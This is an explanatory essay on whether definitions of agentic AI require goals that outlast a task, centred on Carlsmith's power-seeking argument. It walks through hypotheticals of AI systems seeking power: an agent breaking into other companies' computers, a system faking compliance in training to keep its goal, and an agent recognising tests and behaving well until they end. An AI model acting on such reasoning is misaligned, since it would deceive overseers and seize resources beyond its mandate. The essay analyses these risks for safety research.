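# Task-Bound Objectives and Lasting Goals in Definitions of Agentic AI

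## What Carlsmith's definition says, and two ways to read it

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and extinction is the clearest example. Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to one in several ways. For instance, people might use AI systems to develop weapons. Another risk comes from systems that plan by working out which actions would bring about a given result. More power over people and resources would help bring about a great many results. If the designers never intended the result, and nobody can stop the system, humanity could permanently lose control of its own future.

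This argument assumes that the systems have objectives, but the word "objective" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a navigation program has an objective from the time a driver enters an address until the car arrives. In the strong sense, an objective persists from day to day and concerns a distant state of the world, such as a person's hope that a forest will still be standing in a hundred years. Writers on AI risk use the word in both senses and disagree about which one the argument requires.

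### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out a version of the argument that later writers often restate. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build "APS" systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
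3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

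Carlsmith put the chance of the whole chain at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

APS stands for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power would achieve. Agentic planning is the part of the definition that involves objectives. The argument's first premise introduces the definition and the next three refer to APS systems, so "objectives" must mean the same thing in all four. Summaries can obscure this. Carlsmith's abstract mentions only "relevantly powerful and agentic" systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which criticizes the argument, examines a short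 form with the same wording. Readers of these summaries have to supply their own idea of "agentic".

### Agentic planning and what it leaves open

Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making plans and carrying them out "in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. The system first uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, then selects actions whose outcomes score well by some criterion, which is the objective. Carlsmith's standard examples are people planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, working out the safest way to cut down a tree, and designing a part for a particle collider. A system with any kind of internal machinery qualifies if its workings are close enough to these two steps that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it follows them.

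MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to plan its moves, passes this test. A thermostat fails because it doesn't plan with a model. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request also fails, unless it produces the plan to choose outputs that promote its objectives. Passing the test is not enough to make something an APS system. The Go program AlphaGo counts as an agentic planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

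Carlsmith intends the definition to pick out the kind of goal-oriented thinking to which arguments about the usefulness of power apply. Carlsmith then lists what the definition does *not* assume, and much of the list concerns duration and stability. The system's objectives need not be simple, long-term, constant across circumstances or neatly reducible to a set of intrinsic values. The system need not plan agentically in every situation, and its planning may be "episodic" rather than "ongoing" and "open-ended". A footnote explains that a system can be an agentic planner once it has a task without necessarily having "other, ongoing objectives" when it has no task. It can even plan for the sake of a single action.

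### Instrumental convergence

The arguments about the usefulness of power rest on a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so that one can predict something about an agent's behaviour without knowing what it is ultimately after. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on work by Stephen Omohundro, Carlsmith lists five:

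- survival, since a system that still exists can usually do more for its objective;
- goal preservation, meaning action to stop one's own goals from changing, since a system that keeps an objective will go on promoting it;
- better cognition;
- better technology;
- more resources.

Carlsmith's own, more specific hypothesis concerns misaligned behaviour, which is unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives rather than by incompetence. Carlsmith holds that if an APS system would in some circumstances plan strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective, we should by default expect that it would also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. The reason is that power helps with objectives almost by definition, because a planner with more options is more likely to have a good one.

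An experiment by the AI company OpenAI gives a small illustration. Two teams of AI players played hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned reward for handling the objects, but both learned to control them, and the hiders learned to lock a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning these players did. But controlling the ramp was useful even though the reward covered nothing beyond the game.

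Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as empirical, with possible exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid might have a flaw in its objectives that makes it send power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This behavior would be misaligned and could do serious harm, but the system might never consider hacking into more computers or resisting an operator who tries to take it off the grid.

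Thorstad questions a different step in the argument. Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad, who also cares about other things, would rob a bank given the chance. Even if agents do pursue power, we need a further argument to show that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering everyone. The duration of an objective matters to the first claim, because power helps an agent only if there is time to use it before the objective lapses.

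### The minimal and the demanding reading

On the minimal reading, an objective is whatever criterion a planner uses to rank the expected results of its options, and it only has to last long enough to guide one plan. A task-scoped objective, which comes with a task and ends when the task is finished, cancelled or out of time, is enough. On the demanding reading, the relevant objectives are preferences about how the world turns out that a system keeps from one task to the next.

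The minimal reading is clearly the right account of what Carlsmith wrote, since the list of non-assumptions rules out the other one almost word for word. The later discussion of myopic systems, whose objectives count only results in the near future, also supports it indirectly. Carlsmith considers myopia as a way to make APS systems safer, though an imperfect one, because people will want to automate long-term projects and training may produce longer-term objectives anyway. The proposal would make no sense if APS systems had long-term objectives by definition.

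The case for the demanding reading has to rest on the definition's purpose. If the arguments about power work only for systems with lasting goals, a definition that admits MuZero and a route planner is too broad for those arguments. Carlsmith offers some support for this view in the same discussion, observing that the most paradigmatically dangerous systems plan in pursuit of long-term objectives. Such systems have more time to gain and use power, and more reason to accept a temporary disadvantage, such as behaving well in order to get deployed. Carlsmith later made an adequate time horizon an explicit condition for worrying power-seeking. So the demanding reading is best taken as a claim about what the argument requires rather than about the definition's wording.

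The choice of reading changes which of the six premises are hardest to defend. Under the minimal reading, the first two are comparatively easy to accept, because planning towards a result is useful in nearly any complex job and companies have strong reasons to automate it. The difficulty is then in the third and fourth premises, which have to connect this modest planning to dangerous power-seeking. Under the demanding reading, that connection is easier to make, but one must show that people will build systems with lasting goals, or end up with them by accident.

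Some restatements of Carlsmith's premises add duration. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sets the premises in a table beside the claims that the review uses. The claim beside agentic planning is that some systems will "pursue goals consistently over long time periods". Hadshar notes that the two columns are closely related but not identical, and in this row they differ exactly as the two readings do. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that draws heavily on Carlsmith, opens its argument with the claim that humans will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. A footnote there gives a minimal account of goals, which requires only that a system model outcomes, reason about how to achieve them and take steps to do so, as MuZero does within a game.

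### Four properties in one phrase

On the demanding reading, the definition requires something like a stable, outcome-directed goal. That phrase combines four properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others. Suppose a user gives a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs on a computer) ten hours to move a company's billing software to a new database.

The time horizon of an agent's objective is how far into the future the results that count may lie. This is different from how long the work takes. If the user asks only for software that passes its tests when the session closes, the horizon is ten hours. If the user asks for the design that will cost least to maintain over five years, the work still takes ten hours but the horizon is five years. An objective can also have a long horizon with none of the other properties. Suppose the user tells the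 agent that it must never send an invoice without human approval, and the agent therefore declines to leave behind a scheduled script that would send one on its behalf in three years. An event three years away affects its choice, but the rule covers only the agent's own actions, so the agent would leave a colleague's identical script alone. The agent also applies the rule in some folders and overlooks it in others, and it no longer has the rule once the session closes.

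An objective is persistent if it outlives the task. Suppose that in this job, and in every later job for any user, the agent prefers a step with a log entry to the same step without one. Training could produce this preference, so the agent needs no memory of earlier jobs. The preference lasts, but it concerns only the next command and how the agent works. It is also erratic, since the agent sometimes reverses it for no reason that anyone can find.

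The criterion may rate either a state of the world or the agent's own conduct. Working billing software at hour ten is a state of the world, or outcome, and it counts the same whether the agent or a human engineer repairs the last fault. An agent can aim at outcomes without having anything else on the list. It might give up speed for reliability at hour three, then reverse that trade at hour six without having learned anything new. Its choices might also take no account of what happens after hour ten, and it might carry nothing over to the next job.

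Consistency means ranking the same options the same way each time they come up. An agent that takes every file through the same checklist is consistent. It evaluates how well it follows the steps, and would keep following them even if they clearly weren't producing working software. It considers only the current file and drops the checklist when the session ends.

To do this job well, an agent needs some focus on outcomes and enough consistency to finish what it starts. It needs a horizon beyond ten hours only if the user's request requires one, and it doesn't need persistence.

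Published definitions tend to combine these properties in different ways. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) breaks agency into six abilities: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Consequentialism corresponds roughly to the focus on outcomes, scale includes the time horizon, and coherence partly covers both persistence and consistency. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes "broadly-scoped goals", which apply to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". Because of the "or", a goal can qualify for its long horizon alone, or because it applies to many tasks. Hadshar's phrase about pursuing goals consistently over long periods requires consistency and persistence but does not require a long horizon. An agent that spent ten years making sure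 each day's invoices went out by evening would satisfy it, even though its objective never extended beyond that day.

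## The case that a target lasting as long as the plan is enough

A planner chooses a plan and then carries it out over time. If its idea of a good result changes partway through, the later steps serve a different end from the earlier ones, and the plan will usually fail. Planning therefore seems to require a target that lasts from the choice of plan to the final step, but it doesn't seem to require one that lasts any longer. For example, if a courier forgets an address after delivering the parcel, that doesn't make the route any less well planned.

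Work on planning in philosophy and economics mostly supports this central argument for the minimal reading, though it also suggests that even the first requirement is a little too strong.

### What keeps a plan going

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of how people carry plans through in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want a cigarette all afternoon and reasonably resist, but someone who intends to post a letter today and neither posts it nor changes their mind has made some kind of mistake. People also don't readily reconsider their intentions. A woman who decides on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Friday doesn't reopen the question every morning, although an airport strike would give her a reason to. Most intentions are partial plans, which people fill in as they go. On Monday she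 has settled only the city and the day, so she still has to find a hotel, and she can't book a dental appointment for Friday afternoon.

Bratman explains this stability by its usefulness to people, who have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Neither reason requires an intention to last after the plan is complete. Once the traveller is home, she has no remaining intentions about that trip. Bratman's account also covers standing policies, such as always booking an aisle seat, but a person can plan one flight without such a policy.

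Carlsmith includes a similar requirement in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a 2024 post on what it would take for an AI system to attempt a takeover. The system's later behaviour has to be coherent enough that it carries out the plan it chose, rather than turning to a conflicting priority that makes the plan fail. People often fall short of this, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. How much coherence a system needs depends on the plan, since something has to keep the plan going until it is finished, whether that takes ten minutes or twenty years. On the minimal reading, then, an objective can be long-lasting, but it doesn't have to outlast the plan it guides.

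### A target that changes halfway

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) studied planners whose preferences shift before they finish. He considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period and picks the schedule that looks best today. The person weights the satisfaction at each date by λ, which depends on how far away the date is, so the weights change as the dates get closer. Strotz proved that the person will keep to the original schedule only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that each extra year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion.

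Suppose instead that this year has a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.45. Today, the two later years count almost equally, so the person plans to divide the savings about evenly between them. A year later, the weights on those two years are 1 and 0.5, so the person wants to spend most of the money at once, despite having learned nothing new.

People who don't foresee this are Strotz's "spendthrifts", who keep making plans and overturning them. People who do foresee it can precommit, which means closing off later options. Strotz, for example, took a nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments, even though he could have used the interest. Those who foresee it but can't precommit can instead choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

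In Strotz's case only the weights on different dates change, but the same choices arise when the target itself changes. Imagine a program that runs an automated workshop on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday its objective counts only tables, and at midnight it switches to counting only chairs. By Monday's objective, a large table is worth 10 but takes both days, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. A small table takes one day and is worth 4. On Monday the program can give up 1 unit of value to lock the machines so that they finish whatever they have started.

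A program that doesn't predict the switch starts the large table, with a predicted score of 10. On Tuesday it abandons the table to make chairs, so it scores 0 by Monday's objective. A program that does predict the switch can calculate that a large table will score 0 if it leaves the machines unlocked and 9 if it locks them, while a small table will score 4. It therefore locks the machines. Without a lock, it would make the small table.

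The first program shows why a target normally has to last until the work is done. The second finishes its large table even though its target lapsed at midnight, because the lock took the target's place. So something has to keep a plan going until it is finished, and a lasting target is only the most common way to do that. Nothing has to last longer than the plan. Changing the objective on Wednesday would not have affected any score in the example.

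The lock also closely resembles goal preservation, since the program uses it to protect Monday's plan from Tuesday's objective. A planner can have a reason to do this even if its objectives cover nothing beyond Tuesday night. Whether it should is harder to say, because by Tuesday's objective the lock wastes a day that could have been spent on chairs. Strotz, who wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", thought there was no neutral way to settle such conflicts.

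### Why MuZero counts and a written plan does not

Game-playing programs reconsider their plans at every turn, but their moves still fit together because the programs judge each position by the same standard until the game is over. Before each move, AlphaGo simulates different sequences of moves, estimates which are most likely to end in a win, and plays the move that comes out best. It searches again after its opponent replies. MuZero searches in a similar way, but uses a learned model instead of the rules. Neither program needs Bratman's resistance to reconsideration, because both have enough computing power to search again each turn.

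Carlsmith considers that enough. He also counts AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, as a planner, and tentatively some self-driving cars. He is unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, because it carries out long, complex strategies but might not represent their long-term consequences. A system that plans in order to take one action is therefore clearly a planner, even though one that pursues a long strategy might not be.

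MuZero is an imperfect example of a target that expires, because its training gives it the same objective of winning in every game. But it doesn't sacrifice one game to improve its chances in the next, and its objective doesn't cover anything after the final move. A navigation program is a better example, since each driver enters a new destination that replaces the old one.

The language model that writes a business plan on request falls outside the definition because it may have produced the plan without comparing the effects of writing different texts. In MuZero, by contrast, the search determines the next action. The 2024 post makes the same distinction between being able to plan and having one's behaviour driven by planning. A longer-lasting goal wouldn't help the text generator qualify, because it lacks any goal that its output serves.

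The same generator can be part of a system that does qualify. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job by combining several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of these programs needs to have raising earnings as its objective, but the combination selects and carries out plans for that purpose.

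Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report for its publisher, had a different idea of planning. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he describes it as using simulated experience in place of real experience to improve a system's policy (its overall mapping from inputs to actions). Carlsmith replied that whether a system is planning depends on how it reaches a decision in a particular case. On his view, a neural network whose internal settings never change is planning if it simulates the results of several actions and chooses one. This strongly supports the minimal reading, because it means a system can plan without carrying anything over from one decision to the next.

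Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith, would apply the term more widely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he considers a system that designs molecular machines for people to build. To produce a working design, the system has to focus on the few facts about proteins that affect the outcome and ignore countless others. Soares calls this planning in pursuit of an objective, even if the system only prints the designs.

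Carlsmith was sympathetic, but asked whether that kind of planning would also respond to the usefulness of power. A squirrel, for example, hides nuts for the winter but can't work out what else might help it survive. Carlsmith also described a system whose only goal, on a single pass through its network, is to produce a design that a second system will rate highly. The designs would affect the world, but the system wouldn't have optimized them for taking over the world. Soares answered that a system able to produce working designs would already be close to dangerous, and that reliably giving it such a narrow goal would require solving the hard part of the alignment problem. They disagree about how safe such a system would be and how hard it would be to build, but neither objects that a goal lasting a single pass is too brief to be a goal.

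### How other definitions treat duration

Some definitions of agentic AI mention long periods of time, which could suggest that the minimal reading differs from common usage. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic systems as able to take actions that consistently contribute to goals "over an extended period of time", without anyone specifying their behaviour in advance. Taken alone, that description seems to support the demanding reading.

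The rest of the paper, however, suggests that a goal need only last as long as the plan. A footnote allows external goals, such as following a set of instructions, and the paper generally assumes that people will set the goals. In one example, a user asks an assistant for help baking a chocolate cake tonight. The assistant works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe, and the goal no longer exists by bedtime. The "extended period" is how long the system can keep working towards a goal, which is compatible with dropping the goal afterwards. Shavit and colleagues break "agenticness" into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Long time horizons appear only as one factor that can make an environment complex.

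Two reviewers offered alternatives to Carlsmith's definition. Garfinkel suggested defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and long-lasting power over its users. This definition requires the power to last but doesn't require the system to have a goal. Carlsmith objected that it would include "oracle-like" systems, which can generate plans without using them to pursue anything. Soares preferred to think about systems that can reason deeply enough to reach extremely dangerous technologies, and didn't mention goals.

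The table sets these beside Carlsmith's definition, a narrower usage from a 2025 essay by Carlsmith, and the accounts by Ngo and Hadshar.

| Source | What makes a system agentic, or worth worrying about | Must a goal outlast the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world | No |
| Garfinkel, in the Open Philanthropy review | Can predict which actions would give it great and lasting power over its users | No, and it needs no goal |
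| Soares | Can reason deeply enough to reach extremely dangerous technologies | No |
| Shavit and colleagues | Achieves complex goals in complex environments, adaptably and with little supervision | No, and the user may supply the goal |
| Ngo, 2020 | Has six abilities, including planning, scale and coherence | Partly, through coherence |
| Hadshar, 2023 | Pursues goals consistently over long periods | Yes, unless the task is itself that long |
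| Carlsmith, 2025 | Plans, understands its situation, and cares about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful | No, but the goal's time horizon must be long enough |

Only Hadshar's wording comes close to requiring a lasting goal, but a single task that takes years would satisfy it. The last row is narrower than Carlsmith's original definition because "AI agents" in the 2025 essay means, by default, the dangerous kind. Even this narrower definition only adds a condition about how far ahead the results lie. An assistant that manages one retirement portfolio could meet that condition without having any goal after the client closes the account.

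### Too many harmless systems

Critics can object that a definition this wide is useless for identifying dangerous systems. It covers a chess program and perhaps a self-driving car, and nobody expects either to seize power. Neither is an APS system, because both lack strategic awareness, but some APS systems are harmless too. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says that a perfect butler and a perfect AI personal assistant both make plans in pursuit of objectives, with strategic awareness. Carlsmith accepts much the same about Garfinkel's example of a couch potato, except for the advanced capabilities.

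Carlsmith replies that planning was meant to be necessary for the danger, never sufficient. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith described agentic planning and strategic awareness as necessary for getting the worry about incentives to seek power "off the ground". Carlsmith had already written in the original report that whether an agent seeks power depends on its capabilities, objectives and circumstances together. Most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is unlikely to pay off, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. They are planners in both cases, but the cheque is much easier to get.

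This works as a defence of the definition. Oxygen is necessary for a fire, even though most rooms full of oxygen aren't burning. But the defence also means that we learn fairly little about whether a system is dangerous from learning that it plans.

Planning may also be unnecessary. Garfinkel points out that a chess program could learn to protect its queen by playing enough games, without looking ahead. Keeping the queen is useful for almost any way of winning, so the program would have learned an instrumentally useful habit by trial and error. Garfinkel argues that learning could, in principle, produce any behaviour that planning can.

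In practice, trial and error is a poor way to seize power. Garfinkel compares it to a film villain having to learn world domination the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would surely stop the villain after the first few failed attempts. A planner can make its mistakes in simulation, where its overseers may not see them. Carlsmith adds that some tasks leave no room for practice, such as arriving on an unfamiliar planet and having to build a working car by a deadline from whatever materials are there. So planning is probably necessary for the kind of power-seeking that people would fail to catch early, even if it isn't necessary for every behaviour that happens to increase a system's power. The car example also fits the minimal reading, because the need to plan comes from the difficulty of one job with a fixed end.

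The reply is less successful as a defence of the whole 2021 argument. Carlsmith based the instrumental convergence hypothesis mostly on planning, awareness and a flawed objective, and said little about how strong the incentive to seek power has to be. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that earlier work left instrumental convergence "too amorphous", and argues that besides showing that power would help with part of what a system wants, one has to compare the system's best option for seeking power with its best option for behaving well. That comparison includes the chance of failure and anything the system would dislike doing along the way.

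## The case that danger requires lasting goals about outcomes

Getting power usually takes a planner time and involves some risk, and the planner gains nothing until it uses the power for something else. Whether power is worth seeking depends on how far into the future the planner's objective extends.

Suppose an AI agent transcribes old land records, and its only objective is to finish as many as possible by a deadline. It normally transcribes 1,000 a day. It could instead spend 30 days breaking into other companies' computers, transcribing nothing, and then transcribe 2,000 a day. If the deadline is 40 days away, the agent would finish 20,000 records with the break-in and 40,000 without it. At 60 days, both plans would produce 60,000 records, and the break-in would produce more only if the deadline were later than that.

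These figures assume the break-in is certain to work. If it has a 60% chance of working, and failure means the operators shut the agent down with nothing transcribed, the deadline has to be more than 180 days away. If the chance is 50%, no deadline is late enough.

The argument that danger requires lasting goals about outcomes is that most ways of gaining a lot of power are slow, so a system has little reason to try them if its goals cover only the next few hours. If its goals cover the next ten years, it has plenty of time to make up for the effort.

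Persistence can matter too. Suppose the agent receives the records in daily batches, each with an objective that lapses in the evening. No single batch would justify a month spent preparing the break-in. But if the agent has a lasting preference for more transcribed records, whichever batch they come from, the preparation can be worthwhile because the break-in would help with years of work. For a system that handles many short tasks, a goal that outlasts them is the most obvious source of a long horizon, but a single job with a deadline a year away could give the agent the same reason to break in.

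### Planning ability and the scale of goals

Richard Ngo's 2020 account of agency distinguishes skill at planning from having goals that power would help achieve. An AI system might gain power as a means to other goals, for its own sake, or without seeking it, for instance because people hand it over. Most of the debate concerns the first case. Ngo argues that instrumental convergence makes a system dangerous in this way only if its final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power and it pursues its instrumental goals even when that leads to extreme outcomes.

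Planning, in this account, is the ability to consider many courses of action, including long ones. Scale is how much the system's choices depend on effects that are far away or far in the future. Coherence is the degree to which the whole system works towards the plan it judges best, and people lack it when they feel torn or keep changing their goals. A system can have a lot of one ability and little of another. For example, a program might work through a long series of subproblems to answer a question, even though its choices don't depend on anything that happens after it answers.

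These requirements are weaker than they may sound. Ngo told one reader that a system is sensitive to scale if differences in long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes change what it does now. He added that a coherent system doesn't have to keep one goal forever, though a few minutes would be too short. The transcription agent with a deadline a year away could meet both standards.

Ngo also came to think that a goal's scale depends partly on how the agent interprets it. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table, and finds that this would first require world peace, will give up on moving the cup. In Ngo's view, the person gives up because they can tell that the goal only made sense in an ordinary setting, and good values have little to do with it. An agent that pursued the same goal in any setting would have a large-scale goal, and Ngo was unsure which kind of agent training would produce.

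Human history fits poorly with the demanding reading, because people came to dominate the planet without anyone planning over centuries. Many individuals each extended their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. Ngo points out that evolution gave people useful short-term drives, including a drive for power, so it is hard to tell how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about larger goals. This history suggests that many agents with modest goals can together take control from others. But people took millennia to do so, and no other species could understand what was happening and organize against it. An AI system that had to disempower people before they could respond would probably need more foresight.

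### Broadly-scoped goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates instrumental goals with the line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann add that a coffee-fetching robot has this reason to survive only during the errand. They therefore focus on broadly-scoped goals, which can make survival and resources useful for much longer.

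Ngo, Chan and Mindermann observe that even a system that runs briefly could reason about what happens after it stops, and could perhaps start new copies of itself with the same goal. People do something similar when they leave a project for the next generation to continue.

They illustrate why horizon matters with a hypothetical system in training. The system's goal calls for one action, but its trainers reward another. If the goal covers only immediate results, the system takes the action its goal calls for, and training changes the system until it stops. If the goal also covers later results, the system takes the rewarded action throughout training, so training leaves the goal alone. Once training is over, the system takes the action its goal called for from the start. This plan does require a lasting goal, because the system gives up something now for the sake of later situations and gains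 nothing unless it still has the goal when they arrive.

Training tasks are usually smaller and shorter than the real-world tasks that developers care about, so broadly scoped goals would probably have to develop by generalization. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann think such generalization is likely. They cite OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. A more advanced system might similarly learn to follow instructions that take longer to carry out than any in its training. They also suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than the same goal with a time limit.

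The French example is weak evidence for lasting goals about outcomes. It shows instruction-following spreading to another language. A system that also followed year-long instructions might still drop each one after carrying it out. Its general tendency to obey would persist, but the results it aimed at would change with every request.

### A proposal to ban some long-term planners

Long horizons are also central to a proposal for regulation. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. Their main concern was "long-term planning agents", which Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, describes as agents that could plan over extended periods far more effectively than people can. Cohen and colleagues warned that such an agent might deceive people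 and escape their control to achieve its goals. They wanted regulators to forbid developing any long-term planning agent trained with enough resources that it might have these dangerous abilities. As Osogami notes, they didn't specify how much would be enough.

Testing whether an agent is dangerous is difficult for two reasons. A test in the real world could cause the harm it was meant to detect, and in an artificial setting the agent might recognize the test and behave well until it was over. The second problem depends on the agent having goals about what happens after the test, because an agent whose objective ends with the test would gain nothing by waiting to misbehave.

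Osogami accepts the worry but objects to judging the danger by training compute, since much of an agent's reasoning ability can come from computation while it runs. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own instead. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length are very safe, regulators could allow slightly longer ones.

Osogami's proposal would limit how many steps an agent takes rather than how far into the future its objective extends, and an agent could use ten steps to start something that achieves its aim a decade later. The limit could still be useful, because most routes to large-scale power would take many steps whatever the agent wanted. Neither proposal depends on whether a goal outlasts its task. An agent with a single ten-year project could plan far enough ahead to worry Cohen and colleagues, and could take enough steps to worry Osogami.

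### Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue

Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives the most detailed version of the position. By "going rogue", Carlsmith means seeking to gain and keep power in problematic ways that nobody intended. For the standard kind of case, he sets out four conditions on the system's agency and two on its motivations:

1. It can search for plans, choose between them by some criteria, and carry them out.
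2. Planning of this kind drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
3. Its later behaviour is coherent enough that it carries out the plan it chose.
4. The plans it considers include one that involves going rogue.
5. Some part of its motivation concerns outcomes in the world.
6. Its concern with those outcomes reaches far enough ahead for it to gain the power and then make use of it.

The fourth condition can fail in two ways. A system might overlook a rogue plan that it would have rejected anyway, just as an honest employee may never think of embezzling. It might also overlook a plan that it would have chosen. Carlsmith is uneasy about relying on the second kind of failure, because people's safety would depend on a very intelligent system continuing to miss its best option.

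To explain the sixth condition, Carlsmith imagines someone who must finish a coding task in the next ten minutes. Hacking into a lot of extra computing power might help in principle, but there may be no time to do it. How long the horizon must be depends on how fast the system can gain and use power. If the transcription agent could double its speed after a one-hour break-in, with no risk of failure, the two plans would have produced the same amount of work after two hours rather than 60 days. A short horizon therefore offers less protection as systems become faster and more capable. Carlsmith still expects the worst forms of power-seeking to require a fair amount of patience, and when he writes about dangerous agents he has in mind horizons of more than about a month.

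Even a system that meets all six conditions may have no good reason to go rogue. Carlsmith's last set of conditions is about incentives, and requires the system to prefer its best rogue option to its best alternative. He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to leave her normal life and live under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how badly she wants to avoid getting caught, and how happy she is with her current job.

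None of this follows from how long her goals last. She might care a great deal about her life in 30 years and stay honest for that reason. Thorstad makes a related point about AI systems that value several things. To disempower humanity, such a system might have to value some achievable goal so much that the gain outweighed whatever it disliked about doing so. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and argues that ordinary errors in training don't show that it will happen. A long horizon gives a system more time to use power for a goal, but the system must also value that goal enough relative to everything else it cares about.

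A system that could take over the world very easily, and in many different ways, would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that avoided anything it was unwilling to do. Even a slight benefit might then be enough reason to take over. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have this advantage if AI progress were extremely fast, but he doesn't think it is obvious, because other capable systems would already exist and could help contain it.

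### Which of the four properties the danger needs

Of the four properties in the demanding reading, a long time horizon has the strongest case for being necessary. Carlsmith makes it a condition, Ngo includes it in scale, and the argument about what it takes to gain power depends on it directly. One possible exception is a system that wants power for its own sake, perhaps because training repeatedly rewarded it for gaining power. It would need time to gain the power but no further time to use it. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility but sets it aside because it requires a different argument, about which goals training produces rather than what is useful for most goals.

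The argument requires only that part of the system's motivation involve outcomes, and these needn't be what the system ultimately cares about. Carlsmith imagines a system that wants to act in ways that a hypothetical judge would approve of. The judge doesn't exist, so its approval isn't an outcome in the world. But if the judge would want the system to cure a disease, the system has a real outcome to bring about, and power could help it do so.

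Carlsmith requires consistency only within the current plan, so a system could rank options differently in different jobs and still meet his conditions in one of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, go further in defending the argument against the objection that advanced systems won't be coherent maximizers. They reply that a system driven by competing rules of thumb, each triggered by particular circumstances, could still learn to plan and recognize that power is useful. Even without planning, its rules might include dangerous ways of gaining power, because training selects for useful rules.

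This reply shows that inconsistency doesn't make a system safe. The reply is less convincing for plans that take months, because a competing rule could interrupt them at many points. Carlsmith's requirement that the system be coherent enough to finish the plan is easier to defend and doesn't imply one fixed set of values across all tasks.

Lasting goals make some dangers more likely, although Carlsmith's six conditions don't include persistence. Such goals give a system that does many short tasks a reason to consider effects beyond each one, and they give a system in training a reason to hide those goals.

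Lasting goals could also help separate copies of a system to cooperate. Carlsmith notes that AI systems might work together because they share long-term goals or because they have struck a deal. A copy whose only goal is to finish a translation and another whose only goal is to repair a database have no common project unless both also want the same thing to happen in ten years. Copies of the same neural network don't necessarily share such a goal, since each might seek power only for itself.

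### Whether to expect these conditions by default

Carlsmith expects AI development to produce systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, unless developers change course. Companies want AI systems that can design and run an experiment, complete a week-long coding project or manage a business. Such jobs require planning, follow-through and attention to results. A system that could do them would probably also understand the benefits of power and search widely for plans, although a well-designed one might never consider going rogue. In 2025, Carlsmith judged that existing agents met four of the six conditions, at least weakly. He was less sure that they considered rogue options or looked far enough ahead, and much less sure that the incentives would favour going rogue.

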